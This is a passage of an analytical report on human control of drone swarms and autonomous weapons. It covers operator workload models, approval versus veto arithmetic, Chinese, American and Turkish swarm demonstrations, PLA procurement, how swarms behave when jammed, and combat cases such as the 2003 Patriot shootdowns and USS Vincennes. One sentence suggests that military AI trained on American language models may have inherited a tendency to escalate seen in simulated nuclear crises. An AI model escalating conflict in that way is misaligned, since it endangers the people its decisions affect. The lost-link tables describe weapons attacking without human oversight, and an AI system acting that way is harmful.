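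More recent work suggests that the estimates are still too high. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, point out that neglect time mixes how long a robot can manage alone with how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common formulas both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the error grew as operators misjudged the robot's ability more. Olsen and Goodrich had already noticed that users who distrust a robot intervene sooner. They also warned that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, which does not help a force trying to strike first.

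### Why commanding a group escapes the limit

Seven drones, or three, is far fewer than the 96 or 200 that Chinese institutions say one person can control. The figures are compatible because the formula assumes that the operator deals with each vehicle separately, a restriction that *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) lists among the faults of the older models. An operator may need ten seconds to tell a group to search a valley, whether the group has five drones or fifty. If each group can then work alone for a minute, the operator can handle seven groups, or 210 drones if each group has 30.

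The formula now applies to groups instead of individual drones, and software makes the decisions inside each group, so one operator can supervise more drones without working any faster. This works well for searching. But if a group finds nine vehicles, a person or the software has to decide whether each one is a launcher, and the order to search the valley does not cover those decisions.

A long neglect time can also make it seem that one person can supervise more machines than is possible. A drone may search for an hour without help, then need a full minute of an officer's time when it finds something. One person may therefore be able to keep 200 drones flying usefully but lack the time to judge 200 targets.

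### Thirty targets at once

Suppose a swarm finds 30 targets at the same moment and can hit any of them within seconds. One officer is on duty and needs 60 seconds to review each target.

If the officer must approve every strike, the drones can attack only one target a minute, and the last strike waits 30 minutes. With a 60-second veto window instead, all 30 windows run at the same time, so the officer can review only the first target before they close. Unless the officer vetoes it, that strike goes ahead along with the other 29, which nobody has reviewed.

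More reviewers help both arrangements, but not equally.

| Reviewers | With approval: wait for the last strike | With a 60-second veto: strikes nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 29 |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 27 |
| 10 | 3 minutes | 20 |
| 30 | 1 minute | 0 |

Adding two officers shortens the wait for approval by 20 minutes but allows only two more reviews under the veto. If the targets are launchers that stay in place for just over ten minutes, three officers can approve every strike in time. Where a commander says approval is impossible at this scale, the problem may only be a shortage of two officers.

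Lengthening the veto window to 30 minutes would let one officer review everything. But the first target would then survive for half an hour, compared with one minute under approval, unless the officer could release strikes early. The software could instead open each window only when the officer was free to look. Strikes would then go out at about the same rate as with approval, and the remaining difference would be that a strike goes ahead if the officer fails to decide.

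### What the Chinese demonstrations showed

On 20 January 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch*. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) relays the main claim, that one person can control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles. The footage showed researchers watching the drones' status on a screen. Different drones would scout, jam, act as decoys or attack, and each could change roles.

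Neither account mentions a drone releasing a weapon or describes the orders the operator gave. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, told CCTV that in tests under electromagnetic interference, drones equipped with the team's anti-jamming algorithm could still plan their own routes and search an area together. Xiang did not say whether the 200 drones had flown under jamming, so the two results may come from separate tests.

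On 25 March CCTV showed the Atlas system, made by the state-owned electronics group CETC. Atlas consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV said the system picked out the target representing a command vehicle from three of similar shape and launched a drone that hit it. *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, from the technology site SlashGear, reports that each launcher carries 48 drones and that one command vehicle can manage 96, or two full launchers. A launcher can fire a drone every three seconds, so emptying it would take nearly two and a half minutes.

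CCTV says that one technician can control all 96 drones and compares this to holding almost a hundred kites on one string. It does not say how many drones took part in the strike, whether anyone jammed them or who approved the attack. The system may have chosen the target and waited for the technician to approve the attack, or it may have attacked without approval. The hit is evidence that the software can tell one target from two lookalikes on a training ground, but not that one person can supervise 96 attacks.

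CETC has itself warned against judging swarms by their appearance. In September 2026, as Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports, its research institute wrote that "hundreds of drones flying together" need not be effective in combat. It proposed five criteria:

1. Survivability, including recovery from losses and jamming.
2. Situational awareness, such as seeing through camouflage.
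3. Planning and decision-making.
4. Mission execution, from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment.
5. Autonomous learning and evolution.

None of these criteria concerns human control, so a swarm that no one could stop might score well on all five. The last criterion, evolution, is also one of the five features in the ban that China proposed. The company is therefore aiming for a capability that China's diplomats treat as a danger.

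CETC says it has mastered swarms of identical drones, including their recovery from broken communications. The problems it lists as unsolved include keeping mixed swarms working in heavily jammed areas, finding small targets in cluttered surroundings and inventing new tactics against an opponent who adapts. Because CETC sells swarms, its claims of success deserve more suspicion than its admissions of difficulty. It also complains of hype and duplicated projects in the industry and asks for more realistic drills, which suggests that public demonstrations have shown more than testing has confirmed.

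### The American trials

The best-documented comparison is OFFSET, an American programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested swarms in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe its final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They answer "Yes!", though they helped build the system they were assessing.

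Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* puts the swarm at 130 robots, a mix of small ground vehicles and drones. Its commander wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered tasks such as surveying a building or cordoning off an area. A central program, the dispatcher, could then choose nearby robots with the right equipment. Shane Clark, who worked on the project for the contractor Raytheon BBN, told the magazine that the operator dealt with the robots "as a collective, not as individuals". The team had also prepared multi-phase plans before the exercise, which the commander could start as a whole or in parts, so much of the decision-making took place before any robot moved.

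An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements of speech, movement and other signs. Only 3.2 per cent of its 12,181 estimates indicated overload, and the commander completed the missions. This is good evidence that a trained person can direct 100 robots, although it comes from just two people, who took turns as commander.

The exercise is much weaker evidence about identifying targets. Enemies and civilians were printed tags, similar to QR codes, which a robot could read and look up in a table. A robot "neutralized" a hostile tag by Bluetooth. Real launchers do not carry such tags, so the exercise did not test the judgment that takes an officer most of the 60 seconds in the example above.

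A swarm described as having "one operator" can also need other people to run it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles, including a swarm commander, a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. The commander set the aims and changed the plan but did not direct the robots. The Chinese reports do not say how many people supported the single controller.

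| Demonstration | What the operator did | Weapons released? | Link jammed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Defense Technology, over 200 drones | Said to control the swarm; researchers watched its status | None mentioned | Algorithm tested under interference; unclear for the 200-drone flight |
| Atlas, up to 96 drones | Said to control the swarm; orders not described | Yes, one drone hit a target | Not mentioned |
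| OFFSET, 100 robots or more | Gave tasks to groups and started prepared plans | No, only simulated effects | No jamming mentioned, but robots lost contact at times |

A Turkish test comes closer to a swarm attack. Tu Yike, Song Keyang and Yang Zhibo wrote in PLA Daily in July 2026 that dozens of the company STM's small drones had used onboard algorithms to find and destroy a target with live weapons. The three writers relied on foreign press reports and did not say what role a person played.

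### When the link is cut

A supervisor's veto travels over the same kind of radio link as an approval. Jamming the link blocks both, and the swarm then follows its preset instructions for losing contact. Those instructions determine how much human control remains, whether a person had been approving attacks or supervising them.

| Instruction for lost contact | What the swarm does | Human control that remains |
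|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies home or lands | No attack without a person |
| Search only | Keeps looking and stores what it finds | No attack without a person |
| Finish | Attacks targets that an officer had already approved | Approval, but nobody can cancel it |
| Continue | Attacks anything that fits its rules | None: the human is out of the loop |

Designers could make a supervised swarm stop attacking when it loses contact with headquarters. Headquarters would send a permission signal every second, and the drones would treat a missing signal as a veto. But the enemy could then stop the whole swarm with a jammer. According to DroneXL (2026), jamming has been the cheap and reliable answer to drones for years, and a Chinese paper addresses this weakness with swarms that keep hunting while jammed. The site's writer doubts that the software would work as well in combat as in the paper, but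 takes the intention seriously. That intention matters for human control because a force has most reason to let drones keep attacking without a signal in the heaviest fighting, when identification is also at its worst.

Chinese statements about jammed swarms could fit different instructions. Xiang spoke only of planning routes and searching, which could mean "search only". CETC's engineers went further in a 2026 broadcast quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). They said that "even with zero signal" the drones can complete the mission together and operate "entirely on their own without human controls". This means "continue" if the mission includes attacks on targets that no person has seen, but it could mean "finish" if an officer approved the targets before launch.

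Contact can fail even without enemy interference. The OFFSET robots needed a clear line of sight to their base station, which buildings and terrain could block. Drones flying close together can often still communicate with one another when they cannot reach headquarters, so the swarm may go on coordinating its attacks after losing contact with all its human supervisors. If jamming splits the swarm in two, each half may operate as if it were the whole swarm. A limit of four strikes could then become eight, unless the designers had divided the allowance among individual drones beforehand.

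Tu, Song and Yang describe drones that can go from detection to strike after losing communications and satellite navigation, and ask whether clear and reliable rules exist for them. Their examples are foreign, including a "leaderless swarm" from the American company L3Harris that keeps operating after its command platform is destroyed. They conclude that algorithms cannot replace people in making the final decision. But people cannot send the drones a decision after communications are lost, so this conclusion requires either that the drones stop attacking or that a person has already approved something definite enough to count as a decision.

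### Approving a group, an area, a period or a class

An officer who can't approve every strike can still limit the machines' permission to attack. Four kinds of limit are common.

| What the officer approves | Example | What the machine still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A target group | These 12 vehicles in the clearing | Which drone hits which vehicle, when, and whether a vehicle has changed or moved |
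| An area | Military vehicles inside this valley | Which vehicles are military, and which of them to attack |
| A time limit | Attacks until 14:20 | Everything except when to stop |
| A class of target | Missile launchers | Which objects are launchers, wherever the drones meet them |

Approving a group is closest to approving each strike, because a person has seen the actual targets. The officer with 30 targets could sort them into six groups of five and spend two minutes on each group, which takes 12 minutes instead of 30, but errors can go unnoticed in a group. If the software identifies each vehicle correctly 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, about 23 per cent of groups of five will contain at least one mistake. If all 30 are approved together, the chance of at least one mistake is 79 per cent. The officer also has only 24 seconds per vehicle, and after seeing four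 obvious launchers may not look hard at the fifth vehicle.

The other three limits work without anyone seeing the targets, so their value depends on what the drones are likely to meet. If the software mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a launcher, the chance of a wrong strike is about 2 per cent in a desert valley with 20 trucks. In a district with 20,000 trucks, the software would mistake about 20 of them for launchers. An officer who chose the district would accept a thousand times as many expected mistakes as one who chose the valley, under the same "launchers only" permission.

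Limiting how long a permission lasts reduces wrong strikes in a similar way. If 500 trucks drive through the area each hour, a one-hour permission exposes 500 of them and produces an average of 0.5 wrong strikes, while a 12-hour permission exposes 6,000 and produces an average of six. A short limit also leaves less time for the officer's information to go out of date.

A class limit is the weakest of the four when used alone, because it relies entirely on the software's identification of targets, which an enemy will try to deceive. It does rule out some targets in advance: a swarm permitted to attack only ships should not attack people on a beach, even if the software rates them as a threat. The limit works better for warships on the open sea, which are fairly distinctive, than for trucks that may carry missiles. "Hostile vehicles" is hardly a class at all, since the software has to determine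 what counts as hostile.

Unlike a human veto, a time limit keeps working when the link fails, because each drone carries its own clock. If an approval lapses after ten minutes unless an officer renews it, a jammed swarm would stop attacking within ten minutes. The enemy could still end the attack by jamming, but it might take up to ten minutes, so the force would give up less than if the drones turned back at once. A target list and a class limit also work without contact. An area limit works only if the drones know where they are, and jammers often attack satellite navigation too. Drones can reduce that problem by comparing the ground below with a stored map, as some Russian drones reportedly do.

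For a launcher hunt, a defensible permission would let the drones attack only launchers, in one sparsely populated valley, for ten minutes, with no more than four strikes before an officer looks at the results. The pause matters because drones running the same software tend to repeat the same error. If the first two "launchers" turn out to be fuel trucks, the officer can stop the other drones before they attack the rest of a civilian convoy. The officer needs a working link to see the results, so the drones should also have to hold fire after the fourth strike if they receive no message.

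Such an officer has decided less than a person who examined each vehicle, but much more than one who released 200 drones over a province until Friday. A government could describe both the officer's approval and the province-wide release as human control of a swarm. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know the size of the area, the length of the permission, the number of strikes allowed and the instruction for lost contact. The published accounts of the university's test and of Atlas give none of these details.

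## Procurement, parades and exercises: what the PLA has built

The PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collects the notices. In 2021 CSET estimated that the PLA was investing roughly as much in AI as the US military, and expected the PLA to use AI to erode the US advantage in undersea warfare. The notices that PLA units published in 2023 and 2024 fit that forecast.

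### What PLA units asked for

Probasco and colleagues started from more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals. They used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large share themselves and checked the Chinese text. Many units wanted help finding ships and submarines, such as software that recognizes a submarine from sonar data or improves a torpedo's homing. Others asked for software that spots camouflaged people or helps a missile pick out its target from the background. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

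Most of the targeting requests concern finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concern assessing damage. An officer normally approves or vetoes a strike after tracking and before damage assessment, so the requests contain little about the decision to fire. They show that PLA units were trying to save time before an officer considers a target, which is also where the largest savings would come, according to the engineering papers.

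The budgets were mostly small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the requests were for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later studies. A rule on human approval could easily appear in the documents they left out, or in classified ones. Their evidence is also hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld the references. The word "target" (目标) is ambiguous too, since in a request about satellites it may mean only an object to detect.

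### Who won the contracts

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 notices naming the winners of AI-related contracts over the same two years. An award is stronger evidence than a request because the PLA has chosen a supplier, but the notice doesn't show whether the product arrived or worked. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That average could pay for software or a test rig, but not for a fleet of combat aircraft. The number of notices rose by about a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024.

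In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. Three state-owned groups won the most: CETC, which makes the Atlas swarm system; CASC, a space and missile company; and Norinco, an arms maker. But among the 338 suppliers with two or more contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues caution that many of these companies probably have informal or hidden ties to the state.

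This variety may help the PLA get good commercial software quickly. It also complicates human control, because a targeting system could combine programs from several companies. If one program treats an officer's silence as refusal and another treats it as consent, the combined system may do something that neither company intended. The PLA would need a common standard to prevent this, and it would probably classify a standard for weapons.

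### Norinco's Intelligent Precision Strike System

The most direct public statement about human control of a Chinese strike system comes from a video that Norinco showed at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 to advertise its Intelligent Precision Strike System. The PLA has used the system in an exercise. According to Defense One, the system sends out drones, builds a model of the battlefield from their data, tracks targets, plans strikes, distributes firing information and carries out follow-up strikes. The video says almost all of this happens autonomously, except giving the commands to fire.

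Taken at face value, this is human approval. In the hunt for a missile launcher, the system would find the vehicle and prepare the strike, then wait for an officer's command to fire. But one command might cover a single missile or a list of 30 targets. It is also unclear whether a follow-up strike would need a new command if the target survived. If it didn't, the system could fire again at a vehicle it had misidentified.

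A manufacturer also has reasons to reassure buyers, and the PLA's version may have settings that Norinco does not advertise. South Korea's border sentry gun, for example, normally waited for a command but reportedly had an automatic mode. Still, Norinco was trying to impress customers with automation and could have claimed that the system did everything. Its exception for firing is modest evidence that its customers want a person to give the order.

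### Aircraft and ground robots since the 2025 parade

At the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA prominently displayed ground robots, aerial and underwater drones, and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*. Reports often call such aircraft "autonomous", which could describe either an aircraft that only keeps formation by itself or one that chooses its own targets.

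The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, published that December, called China's recent build-up "historic", as Noury (2025) reports in *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. Probasco and colleagues also cite the Pentagon's account of multi-domain precision warfare, the PLA's "core operational concept", in which AI helps to find and strike weak points in an opponent's forces. The PLA could fight this way with an officer either approving each strike or supervising many at once.

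The next Zhuhai air show opened on 7 December 2026. China Military Online's *Digital and Intelligent Military Equipment Takes Spotlight at Airshow China 2026* (2026) counts more than 460 items in the weapons hall, over 30 per cent of them new or upgraded. Norinco brought a squad of four-legged "robot wolves". ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026) reports that they share one chassis that users can fit with reconnaissance sensors, robotic arms, or automatic rifles and rocket launchers. A buyer may therefore want different rules for the same robot depending on its equipment, since it can safely do more on its own with a camera than with a rifle.

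Xinhua reported that an uncrewed unit organized itself into groups during a mock battle that Norinco staged on 8 December. Xinhua did not say that the unit chose whom to shoot, which would be a much more serious decision. Norinco also combined real vehicles with virtual elements, so the battle is weak evidence of what the robots could do in the field.

The CH-7, a large stealth drone at the show, illustrates how a change of equipment can affect human control. It first flew in December 2025 and can stay up for 16 hours. Wen Xi, an engineer who helped develop it, says it can identify valuable targets and designate them for long-range strikes by other weapons (Zhao, 2026, *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show*). When the CH-7 finds a launcher, it has to pass the target to a missile unit, and an officer can approve the strike at that point. Wen expects the drone to carry its own weapons eventually.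 It would then not need to pass the target on, so its designers would have to build in a pause for approval.

The CH-7's maker also builds the CH-9, which carries up to 490 kilograms of weapons and can fly for up to 40 hours. The CH family now includes two cheap drones for mass production, according to *China’s CH drone family showcases new frontiers at Airshow China 2026* (Deng, 2026). If the PLA buys many of these without training more operators, each operator will have less time per drone.

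Hongshan, a control system from a CASC subsidiary, would connect drones, ground vehicles and boats and use AI to generate strike plans. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company planned to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia, about 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, told Liang that the machines at the far end must be able to decide for themselves to compensate for satellite delays.

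Signal delay is a good reason to let a drone steer itself. A signal sent through even a high-orbit satellite takes about a quarter of a second to arrive, which is long enough to cause trouble for someone flying a drone around an obstacle. But that delay hardly matters to an officer who needs a minute to decide on a strike. Losing the link altogether would be a much stronger reason to let the machines attack on their own.

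### Language models at headquarters

The Chinese military uses language models mostly for staff work. Defense One describes Aiwu LLM+, which a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed to help users of command systems plan tasks. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force under the Central Military Commission, so the PLA does not necessarily use its software. A small company, U-Tenet, offers a "decision-making brain" called Tianji for planning operations and analysing intelligence. In the procurement notices, one unit asked for several large models that could work together to process video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

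These decision-support systems could still affect a strike, for instance if a model summarized ten reports about a suspected launcher and left out the one identifying it as a fuel truck. An officer would then approve the strike without knowing about the conflicting report. The brochures and research projects show what developers are offering, but they are poor evidence of how much officers rely on these systems.

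Chinese military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence, according to *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026). If they trained their systems on the American models' answers, the systems may have picked up the same behaviour, perhaps including the tendency to escalate that Kenneth Payne observed in simulated nuclear crises.

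### Exercises and training with Russia

Exercises could provide better evidence than air shows if units report the results honestly. The PLA's own newspaper, PLA Daily, once complained in an editorial that "peace disease" had infiltrated every corner of the force, as Chan reports in *China's army infiltrated by 'peace disease' after years without a war*. Inspectors were then looking for falsified training data. *Peace Disease*, a 2026 study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, still lists falsified training certificates and proficiency reports among the PLA's weaknesses.

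False records would make it hard for the PLA to judge its arrangements for human control. Suppose a battery's officers catch five of 20 planted errors in a drill, and their commander reports that they caught 18. Headquarters might conclude that officers can safely supervise more strikes at once.

Some PLA soldiers may be learning from Russia's war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russians covertly trained by China return to fight in Ukraine* (2026), citing documents and three European intelligence agencies, reports that China secretly trained about 200 Russian soldiers in late 2025, mainly in using drones. Senior officers from both countries had signed an agreement in Beijing that July.

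The same intelligence sources also say that Chinese personnel have gone to Russia for training since at least 2024, according to Meduza (2026). Chyrenko (2026), writing for the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, describes training in drone warfare and urban combat at a range near Volgograd. *Hundreds of Chinese Troops Trained in Russia* (Zakharchenko and Chiu, 2026) reports the largest figure, more than 550 Chinese troops, which Ukraine's military intelligence service provided.

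Beijing denies training the Russian soldiers, according to Reuters' *Russia Approved Secret Military Training for China, Sources Say* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese help for Russia, and intelligence agencies often share information, so agreement among them is not fully independent confirmation. But documents also support the claim, so the two armies probably did train each other's soldiers, though the exact numbers are much less certain.

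Even 550 soldiers would be a tiny part of a force of about two million, but they could teach other units how Russian crews cope with jamming or hide from drones. This would give the PLA some of the practical knowledge it lacks, although the lessons would come from a land war, and a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea and in the air. Training in drone warfare also would not show whether the PLA wants its own weapons to wait for human approval.

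### Which obstacles still hold in late 2026?

Bresnick reviewed Chinese journal articles and found 59, written between 2020 and 2022, that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers, from the PLA, the arms industry and universities, worried about data, sensors, communications, testing and untrustworthy AI. Some of their concerns remain more relevant than others.

| Obstacle | Does it still hold in late 2026? |
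|---|---|
| Little combat data | Yes. Training with Russians offers second-hand experience at best. |
| Poor links between services | Yes, despite a decade of reforms and new joint commands. |
| Weak testing | Probably. Xi was still calling for rigorous testing in July. |
| Untrustworthy AI | Partly. AI has improved greatly since 2022, but an enemy can still deceive it. |
| Dependence on American chips | Probably, but the best evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. |
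| Corruption | Yes, including defective equipment and false records. |
| Purged commanders | Yes, and the problem has grown since 2022. |

Probasco and colleagues found PLA units looking for advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American processors. In April 2026 CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory was still citing PLA procurement documents to argue for limiting China's access to American computing power. A chip shortage would probably affect large planning models more than weapons, because software that recognizes a truck needs far less computing power than a large language model.

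Much of the evidence on the links between services and on the purges comes from Jones and colleagues. They interviewed officers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, many of whom had dealt with the PLA directly. They deliberately focused on its weaknesses to balance studies that stress its strengths, so their selection is one-sided. Foreign sailors and pilots are also better able to judge how a Chinese ship or aircraft behaves than how a Chinese headquarters makes decisions.

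Their finding on "dynamic targeting" matters most for the choice between approval and supervision. They expect that the PLA could have serious difficulty quickly identifying, engaging and assessing targets it has not planned for, such as a missile launcher that has just left its hiding place. If they are right, the officer who approves the strike is not yet the main cause of delay. The PLA could gain more by getting its services to share data than by removing the approval step, and an officer would still check each strike.

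In war, however, the PLA might struggle to maintain that check. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States and its partners attack PLA networks with cyber operations, electronic warfare and long-range weapons, partly to create confusion between commanders, political commissars and levels of command. Such attacks could also cut off the people who approve or veto strikes. PLA planners who expect them have a reason to authorize weapon strikes in advance, even if they would prefer that an officer approve each one.

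### What would show whether a weapon needs approval?

A parade is evidence that a vehicle, or at least a convincing model of it, exists. But a robot wolf with a rifle looks the same whether its operator has to press "fire", has ten seconds to press "stop", or can do neither. Channel NewsAsia's *China showcases stealth fighters, drones at biggest air show* (2026) reports that American officers attended the 2026 air show, but they couldn't have learned from the exhibits which kind of control the operator has.

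Videos are only slightly better evidence of whether a human approves each strike. An officer filmed pressing a button before an explosion may have been approving the strike, starting a search or confirming that the area was clear. If no officer appears, the system may still have required approval, because the editor may have cut that step to make the system look faster.

Other evidence would be much more useful:

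- An operating manual should explain what the weapon does if the operator fails to respond. "Target released after ten seconds" would mean approval, if releasing a target means dropping it from the queue. "Weapon released after ten seconds" would mean a veto.
- A clear picture of the control screen might show a button marked "approve" or one marked "cancel". A countdown alone would be ambiguous, since it might show how long the target will stay in range.
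- Training standards would show what the PLA expects of operators. If trainees fail when they miss a bad strike that the system is about to carry out, they are probably learning to supervise. The standards might also give the number of targets each operator handles and the seconds allowed for each.
- A test in which someone cuts the radio link would show whether the weapon turns back, waits or attacks. If it attacks, an investigator would still need to know whether an officer had approved that target before the link failed.

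Any one of these could describe only one mode or version of the software, so the best evidence would be several that agree, preferably from a unit in service rather than a manufacturer. Some might appear in procurement notices. One PLA request for software to detect deepfakes asked for four detection models and three sets of test data. A request for firing software in the same detail would have to specify what the software does if the operator does nothing.

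## Combat records: what approval and supervision have meant in practice

After a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators sometimes publish details that are missing from sales brochures, such as how the software was set, how long the operators had to act and what they did. The PLA has not fought with these systems, so the cases below come from American, Israeli, Ukrainian and Russian forces.

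### Patriot in 2003: supervising a missile battery

Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air-defence missile system, can operate with either human approval or human supervision. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, but they switched to it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each step. After the war, the Army had great faith in that mode.

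During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives the sequence:

1. As the Tornado began its descent, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad.
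2. The battery sent the aircraft an automatic request to identify itself. It got no answer, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without warning its crew.
3. The operators had about one minute to decide. They launched, in self-defence and within their rules.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little practice in recognizing false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, three minutes passed between the computer's classification and the Tornado's destruction. That fits the inquiry's one minute if the first checks and the missile's flight took the rest.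 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation also found that the crew had followed the existing rules.

People often cite this case as a failure of supervision, and Hawley blames both losses on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. But according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile that destroyed the Tornado. If so, the decision to fire was at least formally a human one, although the crew decided as they had been trained to.

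The second case is a clearer failure of supervision. After the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch, Hawley writes. They left the system in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. In early April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

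The commanders had added an approval step to a supervised weapon without changing its software, and the officer gave his approval without knowing it. A PLA unit that made a similar change in a hurry could make the same mistake.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended and stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time. The board found that the largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full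 of friendly aircraft, and it called for more operator control.

Hawley doubts that operators can supply it by watching. Major General Michael Vane described their job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever human control the rules require. He still favours automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm human operators.

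After the second loss, the U.S. Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for approval, so the change effectively removed Patriot from the war. The change did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

### USS Vincennes: a person decides and gets it wrong

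On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers, not a machine, made the decision to fire, and the ship's Aegis combat system had given him good data.

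*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) is the report of the official inquiry, released with an assessment by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at close range when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. When Captain Rogers learned of the contact, he had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. A sailor had pointed the identification equipment at the airfield and did not move it as the airliner flew on, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft's signal. The crew labelled the contact an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but no one else questioned the label.

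Then the sailor who reported tactical information told the captain that the aircraft was losing altitude, when it was actually climbing. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Analysts later found that the ship's sensors had recorded the flight accurately.

Crowe thought the altitude error probably made no difference, because the aircraft was still closing, had not answered warnings and had come from a military airfield. His judgment deserves some caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that he had first told the public the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, but the inquiry found it climbing and inside the corridor. Still, he was right that a correct altitude reading would not have removed Rogers's other reasons for suspicion.

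Rogers fired on Flight 655 even though the default was to hold fire, because he believed he might lose his ship if he did nothing. That default offers more protection against mistaken attacks when an officer is hunting a parked launcher than when the officer thinks a missile is about to hit.

Better software might have helped the Vincennes crew. A simple program could have compared two altitude readings and displayed "ascending", and Crowe recommended examining a display of this kind. Ding (2024) argues more generally that the way militaries develop software can make its users more likely to fail. On this view, an account of Vincennes should explain why a tired crew had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing when the computer could have displayed it.

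A similar error occurred 36 years later, on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s and hit one. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes how it happened in about as much time as Rogers had. This inquiry was harsher than Crowe had been. According to Task & Purpose, it found that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

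Early accounts of such incidents can be wrong about which weapon fired. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American jets on 1 March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested another Patriot case. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter may have launched the missiles. If so, a pilot rather than an automatic battery probably made the mistake.

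### Gaza: approval in twenty seconds

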